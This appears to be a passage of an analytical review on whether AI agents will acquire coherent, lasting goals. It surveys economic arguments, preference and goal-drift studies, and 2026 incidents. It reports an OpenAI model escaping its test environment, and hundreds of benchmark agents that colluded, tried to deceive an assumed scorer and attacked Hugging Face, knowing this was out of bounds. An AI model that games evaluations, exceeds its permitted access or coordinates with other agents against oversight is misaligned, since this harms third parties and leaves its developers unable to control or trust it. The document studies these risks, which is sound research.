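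Delay matters more when each decision depends on the one before, as when an AI repairs software. A thousand ten-second steps in a row take less than three hours. With a five-minute review after each step, they take about 86 hours, and 83 of those are review time that a faster AI would not reduce.

Branwen adds that human overseers become less useful as the machines improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

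Advice from a tool AI can also lead people to use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool AI for the best plan their resources allow. The AI is one of those resources, and possibly the most capable, so the best plan may well be to use it as an agent.

These arguments give companies a strong reason to let AI systems act without approval, but much less reason to want those systems to have a lasting goal. The shop saves its $3,333 by giving the system authority over refunds, and each refund is a small task that ends. High-frequency trading programs already act faster than anyone could supervise, but their owners tightly restrict what they can do.

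### How making choices improves a system

Branwen's other argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions, because a system learns and computes more efficiently when it can choose what to learn and compute. Suppose engineers want to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a component fails. If they fix all the test temperatures in advance, they need 999 tests, one at each whole degree in between. A program that chooses each test after seeing the last result needs only ten, because it can start at 500, continue at 250 or 750, and halve the range each time.

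Branwen finds similar gains throughout machine learning. A network can focus on the important parts of its input and spend longer on hard problems. A training program can pick the examples the network will learn most from, and another program can search for a better network design. AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

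He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool if it can learn when not to act, since it can then behave like a tool by only answering questions. But the proof compares only what the systems can do, and buyers care about more than that. A buyer who can't tell whether an agent will refrain from acting may prefer a system that can't act, even if it is slightly worse.

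Branwen also uses "action" very broadly. A network that concentrates on one part of a sentence changes nothing outside itself, and the program that picks test temperatures does not need to keep running once it has found the answer. His examples are good evidence that a tool limited to a fixed set of data, as in Karnofsky's description, would fall behind, but poor evidence that the more capable system would have a goal that persists after it has answered the question.

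He answers that no sharp boundary separates a program from its environment. Drivers follow Google Maps, so its recommendations change the traffic it predicts. If developers rewarded such a program for accurate journey times and let it learn from the results, it might learn to improve its accuracy by sending everybody down the same slow but predictable road. Developers who keep expanding a system's choices could therefore give it influence over the world without ever deciding to build an agent. But even this program would need something more before it tried to stop anyone from switching it off.

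### What buyers want from an agent

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) accepts that there are economic reasons to build goal-directed systems but asks how goal-directed they need to be. She contrasts a utility maximiser with a "weak pseudo-agent", which makes some outcome much more likely without looking for every possible way to achieve it. Her example is a household robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably, but it would not invent new ways to tidy or redesign itself to pursue tidiness more consistently.

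She describes a range that begins with an ordinary thermostat. Further along is one that also controls the windows, and far beyond that is a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Customers want systems some way along this range so they can state an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. But if maximisers are as dangerous as advocates believe, smaller versions of the same problem should put customers off long before the far end of the range. Customers who can't describe exactly what they want are better off with a system that doesn't pursue their description too thoroughly.

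The online shop can illustrate this with invented daily figures.

| What the shop lets the system do | Extra profit before losses | Expected losses to the shop | Expected harm to others | Net gain to the shop | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from staff | $1,000 | $50 | $0 | $950 | $950 |
| Grant refunds as well | $3,000 | $300 | $100 | $2,700 | $2,600 |
| Set prices and bargain with suppliers as well | $4,000 | $800 | $900 | $3,200 | $2,300 |
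| Do whatever raises profit | $4,500 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $1,500 | −$3,500 |

The shop does best by letting the system set prices and bargain, although people as a whole would be better off if it stopped at refunds. The shop has no reason to choose the last row. Grace also concludes that companies will probably choose more agency than is good for society, but not the maximum. She adds, as minor evidence, that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to those who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

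The calculation protects the shop only if the shop knows the expected losses. If the system were like the factory planner, harmless only while it was weak or predicted an inspection, the shop would underestimate the losses in the last row and might choose that system. It would also ignore nearly all the damage from a worldwide catastrophe, because that damage would fall on other people. Grace's argument therefore explains much better how companies avoid ordinary failures than how they would avoid the disaster that worries advocates.

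Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that they disappear if the argument is stated slightly differently. Carlsmith's version avoids some of her criticism by not assuming a utility maximiser, but it does not settle how much agency buyers want.

### Long tasks and lasting goals

In early 2019 Shah considered several reasons why people might build goal-directed systems. One is that people want machines to help them achieve their goals, but he pointed out that this requires only that the person and the machine together pursue the goal. Somebody could tell an AI system each morning what to do, and the system could plan only as far as that evening. Such a system could be extremely useful without having a long-term goal, though Shah didn't claim it would be safe, because very powerful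 planning over a single day could do great damage.

He also saw reasons to delegate more to machines. If a machine is much more intelligent than its user, the user will probably get better results by letting it make most of the decisions. Goal-directed search can also find solutions that nobody would have suggested, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

It is hard to train AI systems to do very long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system typically improves by making many complete attempts. Ten thousand attempts at a ten-minute programming job take about 1,700 hours of computer time, which developers can spread across many machines. Ten thousand attempts at running a company for five years would require ten thousand companies. Shah thought developers might train systems on parts of the job instead, but he didn't expect that to work well enough. Language models have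 since made this approach more plausible, because they already have a great deal of knowledge before reinforcement learning begins.

A system capable of very long tasks may still pursue a goal only on its user's behalf. Shah imagined an assistant that pursues one project because he does, then switches when he changes his mind. He thought it misleading to describe this assistant as directed at the first project. It would have no reason to stop him from changing his mind, so it would lack the incentive that makes Omohundro's chess robot dangerous.

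A reader of Shah's post suggested two reasons why some people might want an AI with a fixed goal. It could protect the owner against manipulation. People who don't trust each other might also agree to build an agent whose goal they could all verify, because none of them could later redirect it. These are real economic reasons for stability. A purchasing agent is worth little if any persuasive supplier can talk it into a new objective. But owners would normally want to keep the power to change the objective. Only those who distrusted their partners, or their own future judgement, would pay for a system they couldn't correct.

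Grace doubts there will be much demand for goals that reach very far into the future. People plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead.

### Agents in use

Adoption figures support Branwen's prediction that companies would want systems that act. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, carried out in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own, so a system that works only briefly can count.

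The financial results are less impressive. Only 37 per cent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as in 2025. This figure covers every use of AI at organisations of all sizes, so it doesn't show that agents are unprofitable. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* (2026) compares the figure with a working paper based on answers from nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. In that study, 69 per cent of firms used AI, but 89 per cent reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years.

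Large companies are therefore expanding their use of agents before most organisations can show a profit from AI. They may be afraid of falling behind, as Branwen would expect, or they may hope that the profits will come later. But about a fifth of respondents to the McKinsey survey said that operating costs had constrained their use of AI. About 47 per cent said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, while only about 20 per cent said the same of agents.

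AI systems have become much better at long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's January 2026 figures put the horizon at about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, models that Anthropic released nine months apart. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May the test was too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

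A model with a five-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean a company can leave it alone for five hours. The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear criteria for success, which makes them easier to automate than, say, managing a team. A long horizon also doesn't show that a model has a goal beyond the task.

People who deploy agents have mostly given them little autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners by Melissa Pan and colleagues, found that 68 per cent of the agents they had deployed took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers named reliability as their biggest difficulty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the company's coding agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so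 in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from checking everything to stepping in when something looked wrong.

Some forecasts overestimated how fast this would happen. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. That October, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said it would take about a decade to make agents work properly. The models have improved considerably since then, but in the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents who had expected AI to reduce their workforce was about double the share who reported a reduction a year later.

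Customers do want AI systems that work autonomously and take on longer tasks, then, because they would rather pay for a repaired program than for advice on repairing it. These figures don't suggest that customers want a system with an open-ended goal, but they could get one without asking for it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. It also claims that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, even if the engineers would have preferred a docile tool. Sales figures can't test this second claim, because it is about the effects of training.

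Grace sketched a world in which her doubts proved correct, and only part of the sketch has held up. She imagined that demand would be mostly for systems that transform an input in a known way, as the language and image models of 2022 did, and that companies could easily avoid agents. Large companies have instead sought agents. She also imagined systems that would make plans to help Walmart earn money without trying to control everything that might affect its profits, and this describes fairly well what these companies are buying.

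### What a non-agentic AI would give up

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues revived the idea of tool AI in February 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose it gives a 70 per cent chance to a theory on which nine patients in ten recover with a new drug, and a 30 per cent chance to a theory on which only four in ten do. It would then put a patient's chance of recovery at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75 per cent. A system that aimed to please the drug's manufacturer might mention only the first theory.

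The commercial sacrifice would depend on how often the work needs a decision. To find the temperature at which a component fails, a Scientist AI could recommend each test and let an engineer approve it. If every test takes a day, ten five-minute approvals lengthen the project by about 0.3 per cent. With the same reviews, a software repair of a thousand ten-second steps would take about 31 times as long, a delay that a company selling coding agents could not accept. Grace makes a similar point with a calculator, which is a nuisance to take out for every supermarket purchase but no trouble for a large financial decision. She thinks people with tools might be nearly as good as agents at large and important tasks such as advanced science.

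Bengio and his colleagues also suggest that such companies use the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm and block the action if the probability is too high. The shop could then check all thousand refunds without employing eleven people, which would remove much of the cost of supervision. But the product would contain an agent again, and the non-agentic system would have succeeded commercially by making agents easier to sell. The product's safety would also depend on how well the guardrail recognised harm. This might be a good trade if the guardrail worked.

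### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had already cut back frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

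The pause is evidence that competition does not make restraint impossible. OpenAI had strong rivals and still stopped work on its best models. Branwen had allowed for such restraint, writing that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, although the pressure would remain.

But the pause was brief. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October. METR's estimates imply that time horizons have recently doubled about every three months, so the pause set OpenAI back by roughly an eighth of a doubling. The reference to internal use also suggests that the pause mainly affected OpenAI's own research. Withdrawing an agent that customers were paying for would be a harder test of its restraint.

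The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access when it resumed training. To test the new defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws. Although OpenAI was worried about what its agents might do, it did not turn its models into tools, and it still found agents the best way to check its own security.

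OpenAI kept the agents but reduced what they could access, which is roughly how Grace would expect a company to behave when it bears the consequences of its systems' mistakes. But OpenAI was responding to failures it had already seen, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A developer would have no such reason to pause if its system behaved well until it was much more capable.

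## What experiments and incidents show about coherent goals

Researchers can test whether a trained system has stable preferences by asking it thousands of questions, running it many times on one task, or following it through a long job. Theorems can't settle the question. The experimental results are mixed. Larger models give more consistent answers about what they prefer, but models' mistakes on long tasks tend to be scattered. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company in order to pass a test.

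### Forced choices and fitted utilities

The main evidence for consistent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the earth, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

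They then fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts how often a model will choose x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. As an invented example, suppose a horse has an average utility of 2, a kayak 1 and ten dollars 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the horse over the kayak 84 per cent of the time, the kayak over ten dollars equally often, and the horse over ten dollars 98 per cent of the time. If the model usually chose ten dollars over the horse instead, no set of utilities would fit all three answers well.

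The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. Circular preferences, like those of the agent in the money pump, became rare, appearing in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples in the largest models. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its prizes. In 20 two-step scenarios, they rated an early state roughly by how likely it was to lead to a good final one. That pattern disappeared when the researchers used implausible probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

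Models do not answer such questions at random. But a model could be consistent simply because it has learned what people generally want. For example, most people would rather have a horse than ten dollars.

### Whether the preferences survive a change of question

Critics of such tests say that a model's answers can depend on how the question is presented. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues studied how sensitive language models are to prompt features that should not matter, such as formatting. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to survey questions about cultural values were highly unstable across formats.

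Mazeika and colleagues found one such effect themselves. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was listed as A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, and the averaged answers fitted a utility function much better.

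They also put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typos, with different phrasings, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, which is good evidence against the objection about wording, at least for those two models. It is weaker evidence against the objection about format, because every version still forced the model to choose between two outcomes.

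A forced choice can't distinguish indifference from what Thornley calls a preferential gap, because a model would split its answers evenly in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and ask again. Mazeika and colleagues instead count a model's preferences as more complete when it answers more decisively, so they measure something rather different from the completeness axiom that Thornley doubts.

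The result is weaker but does not disappear when the model can answer more freely. Asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance with many paintings to choose from, but the utility function still got a large minority of answers wrong. GPT-4o's forced choices also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny any such preference if asked directly, and it is not clear that the forced choices reflect its preferences better than the denial would.

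### Whose utility function it is

Another experiment in *Utility Engineering* fits the simulator account better than the paper's description of values "emerging" in a model. A language model answered the questions as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce several different utility functions, depending on whom it is playing.

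A model's default character could still matter a great deal if it kept the same preferences in every job. To test for this, the researchers placed their questions in the middle of long software logs. The model's utilities hardly changed, which is some evidence that they are stable across situations. But the model had only read the logs, and had not spent hours working towards a goal that competed with its stated preferences.

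The models gave mixed answers about their own future. Larger models were more opposed to having their preferences reversed, as Omohundro would expect of an agent protecting its goals, but they were also more averse to gaining power by coercion. According to the paper, these results do not indicate active resistance to change. Training a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73 to 91 per cent.

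Given the trend across 23 models, more capable models will probably also give consistent answers to such questions. It is less clear whether they will act on those answers. A person can rank 500 outcomes consistently without trying to bring most of them about. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, none newer than early 2025, mostly had no opportunity to try.

### Repeated mistakes and scattered mistakes

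A different way to look for a goal is to examine failures. A system that pursues the wrong goal consistently should go wrong in the same way each time, while one that loses its way should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

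For programming tasks, they recorded which tests a model's code passed in each of 30 attempts. The table applies their formula to three imaginary agents, each writing code that has to pass four tests. For each test, the squared bias is the square of the average failure rate, and the variance is the average squared difference between each result and the average result.

| How the agent fails | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
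|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same test in every attempt | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| One test in every attempt, each equally often | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| Each test in one attempt out of ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two agents make the same number of mistakes. A programmer could soon find the first agent's fault because it is always in the same place. The second agent's mistakes would look random. The third agent performs better than both but scores as the least coherent.

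Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more scattered, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

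Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt at one of the safety questions, which was about being disconnected. We would expect a system with a settled goal of staying on to respond more consistently, unless it was hiding that goal.

The effect of model size varied with the task. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though the paper describes this trend as noisy. In another experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

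The networks in that experiment had at most five million parameters, so they are weak evidence about how a frontier model would behave. The finding about length is much better supported, and it bears on Carlsmith's argument that a system needs execution coherence to carry out a long plan. An agent whose errors become more varied the longer it works would struggle to carry out a long secret plan.

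### What the split can't detect

The measure doesn't show why a system fails. A model that has learned one wrong fact about chemistry will repeat the mistake every time, which counts as pure bias, although the model isn't pursuing a goal. A model that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in a hundred, always for the same reason, would score as 99 per cent incoherent, because its error of 0.01 would consist of 0.0001 in squared bias and 0.0099 in variance.

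This matters more as systems improve. If an agent fails every test with the same probability q, variance makes up a share 1 − q of its error, so that share rises automatically as failures become rarer. Real models don't follow this simple pattern, since larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. But rare failures tend to look scattered whatever causes them, and a takeover attempt would presumably be rare.

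The link between length and variance may not last either. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, roughly in proportion to the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and average over several. But it can check its work along the way, and models released since then complete much longer tasks, so developers have evidently found ways to stop errors from accumulating, at least in software.

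In all the study's tasks, the stated objective was what the researchers wanted: the right answer or working code. They worry that if a system is trained on a poorly chosen objective, the gap between that objective and what its developers want would cause most of the error as the system improved, because the other sources of error would shrink. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that a capable model will pick up a strange goal of its own, but not against Russell's worry about poorly chosen objectives.

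### Effort, distraction and drift

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its capabilities for a given goal, and they measured it on four tasks that each combine several skills. Roughly, if separate tests of a model's skills suggest that it could complete 80 jobs in 100 and it completes only 60, the shortfall is a sign that it isn't fully using those skills.

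Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed by this standard. That makes them less like a paperclip maximiser, which would use all of its abilities to pursue its goal. But the researchers set the goal in these tests, so a high score wouldn't show that a model had a goal of its own.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined both an agent's behaviour and its internal activity. The study first checked what the agent could do, then altered its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first. Harder versions of the task and irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The study also trained simple detectors on the agent's internal activity to test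 whether it carried information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. An agent that can handle intermediate goals has one of the abilities that instrumental convergence requires, though objects that only resemble its goal can still misdirect it.

Agents can also drift from their goals over time. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. They also had agents pursue one goal as a means to another and checked whether they returned to the original. All the agents drifted more when a task required them to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure, although some held to their goals much better than others. The researchers found evidence that as the text an agent is processing gets longer, the agent increasingly continues the pattern of its earlier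 actions.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, argues that pressure from context can undermine an agent's goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over very long runs.

Goal drift counts against the assumption of a stable goal, but it doesn't always make an agent safer. An agent told to raise money for a project might keep raising money after it had lost track of the project. Omohundro's robot would collect resources because they served its goal, whereas this agent would collect them because it had been doing so already, and it might cause people just as much trouble.

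These tests are also weak evidence about systems a few generations from now. Existing models perform very differently on them, and developers have a reason to reduce drift because customers want agents that can do longer jobs. It is still unclear whether steadier agents would consistently pursue a goal that their customers never gave them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for cyberattack skills. Each agent had to break into a target program using one particular flaw and was told that any other approach would fail. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another.

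OpenAI afterwards gave limited access to outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

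The agents wanted to pass and, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), had a general way of producing the answers within four hours. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and some hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues to how it worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

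An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could assign each agent more than one motive. It labeled 97 as looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or login details. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely.

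Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered the email social engineering. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

The investigation has considerable limits. It took six days on OpenAI's premises, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read records often millions of tokens long. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and a commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report called the terms for access extremely restrictive. The agreement also excluded the most important question for understanding the agents' goals, which is how the behaviour arose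 in training.

### Two readings of the attack

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) observes that the models chose to do something that would have been a serious crime for a person, "all just to cheat on a benchmark". This is a very good illustration of the "competence, not malice" argument, but critics can describe the same week's events as a series of mistakes by OpenAI.

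| What happened | Read as competence without malice | Read as a failure of oversight and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks had no permitted solution | Agents looked for other ways to pass | OpenAI gave agents large budgets for work that nobody could do honestly |
| Agents knew that the attack was out of bounds | Understanding the rules didn't make them follow the rules | Instructions were the only barrier left |
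| About 700 agents joined in | Copies of one model readily took up the same aim | The isolation failed, and messages from a few agents steered the others |
| The attack lasted for days | The agents worked around obstacles | OpenAI didn't notice |

The engineering case is strong. Agents had been using message boards in training since May. In early July their activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security staff investigated, and within days the company restarted its experiments. The filters that normally block cyberattacks were off for the test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes work with outside advisers on changes to the company's technology, policies and procedures, which is how a firm responds to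 an industrial accident.

But faulty isolation explains only how the agents got out, not why they went looking for the scorer. The two readings are compatible, since one concerns what the agents were trying to do and the other why nobody prevented it.

The written instructions were clear, and the agents understood them. If an objective was "badly specified", it was probably the one used in training, which may have rewarded passing more reliably than it rewarded passing by permitted means. This is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check it. Pinker's claim that a machine clever enough to cause havoc would understand what people meant is true of these agents, but their understanding didn't protect Hugging Face.

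### Which assumptions the attack supports

The attack most strongly supports the assumption of conflict. The agents' aim conflicted with the interests of OpenAI and Hugging Face, and no hatred was involved. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people, although the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks.

The evidence on unity falls between the two sides. Agents divided up the work of the attack, with no single mind running it. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, but the agents also got in one another's way. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about forty seconds for objections. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it. Copies of a model share the same dispositions, so a crowd of them may act together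 far more readily than a crowd of people would. The attack resembled the many cooperating systems in Carlsmith's argument much more than Bostrom's integrated intellect.

The attack also looks unlike the scattered failures that Hägele and colleagues expect on long, difficult tasks. But the attempts they studied were independent, while the agents in July read each other's messages. Sharing results may have corrected individual errors, much as averaging answers does, so a group could be more consistent than any of its members.

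The agents' aims outlasted some of the agents. One agent that had concluded its task was impossible passed its notes to a newer copy with the same task, which carried on the work. A goal can evidently persist in shared notes even if each agent holds it only for a while. But all of this concerned one evaluation, and there is no evidence that the agents shared a goal before the test or would have kept pursuing it afterward.

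Some agents even ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt in order to give the others information. An agent that maximised its own score would do this only if it had nothing to lose. Many of them believed that they had already failed, so they often had little to lose, but at least one had a large budget left and needed persuading. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. Whatever the cause, neither a simple drive for self-preservation nor a single fixed score describes them well.

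This is awkward for Drexler because each agent had a bounded task, yet together they went after credentials and computing infrastructure that belonged to other companies. The narrow goals did little to limit what the agents would use to achieve them. The larger budgets, which let some agents run for many days, presumably made this worse.

None of this is evidence of overwhelming competence. The attack used at least three previously unknown security flaws, by Epoch AI's count, which is a serious achievement. But the agents spent days trying to outwit a scorer that didn't exist. A large share of them stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

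That mistake makes it difficult to extrapolate from the July incident to better systems. A more capable agent might have worked out that nobody was reading its records, submitted the answers and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have seen excellent test results and had no attack to investigate.
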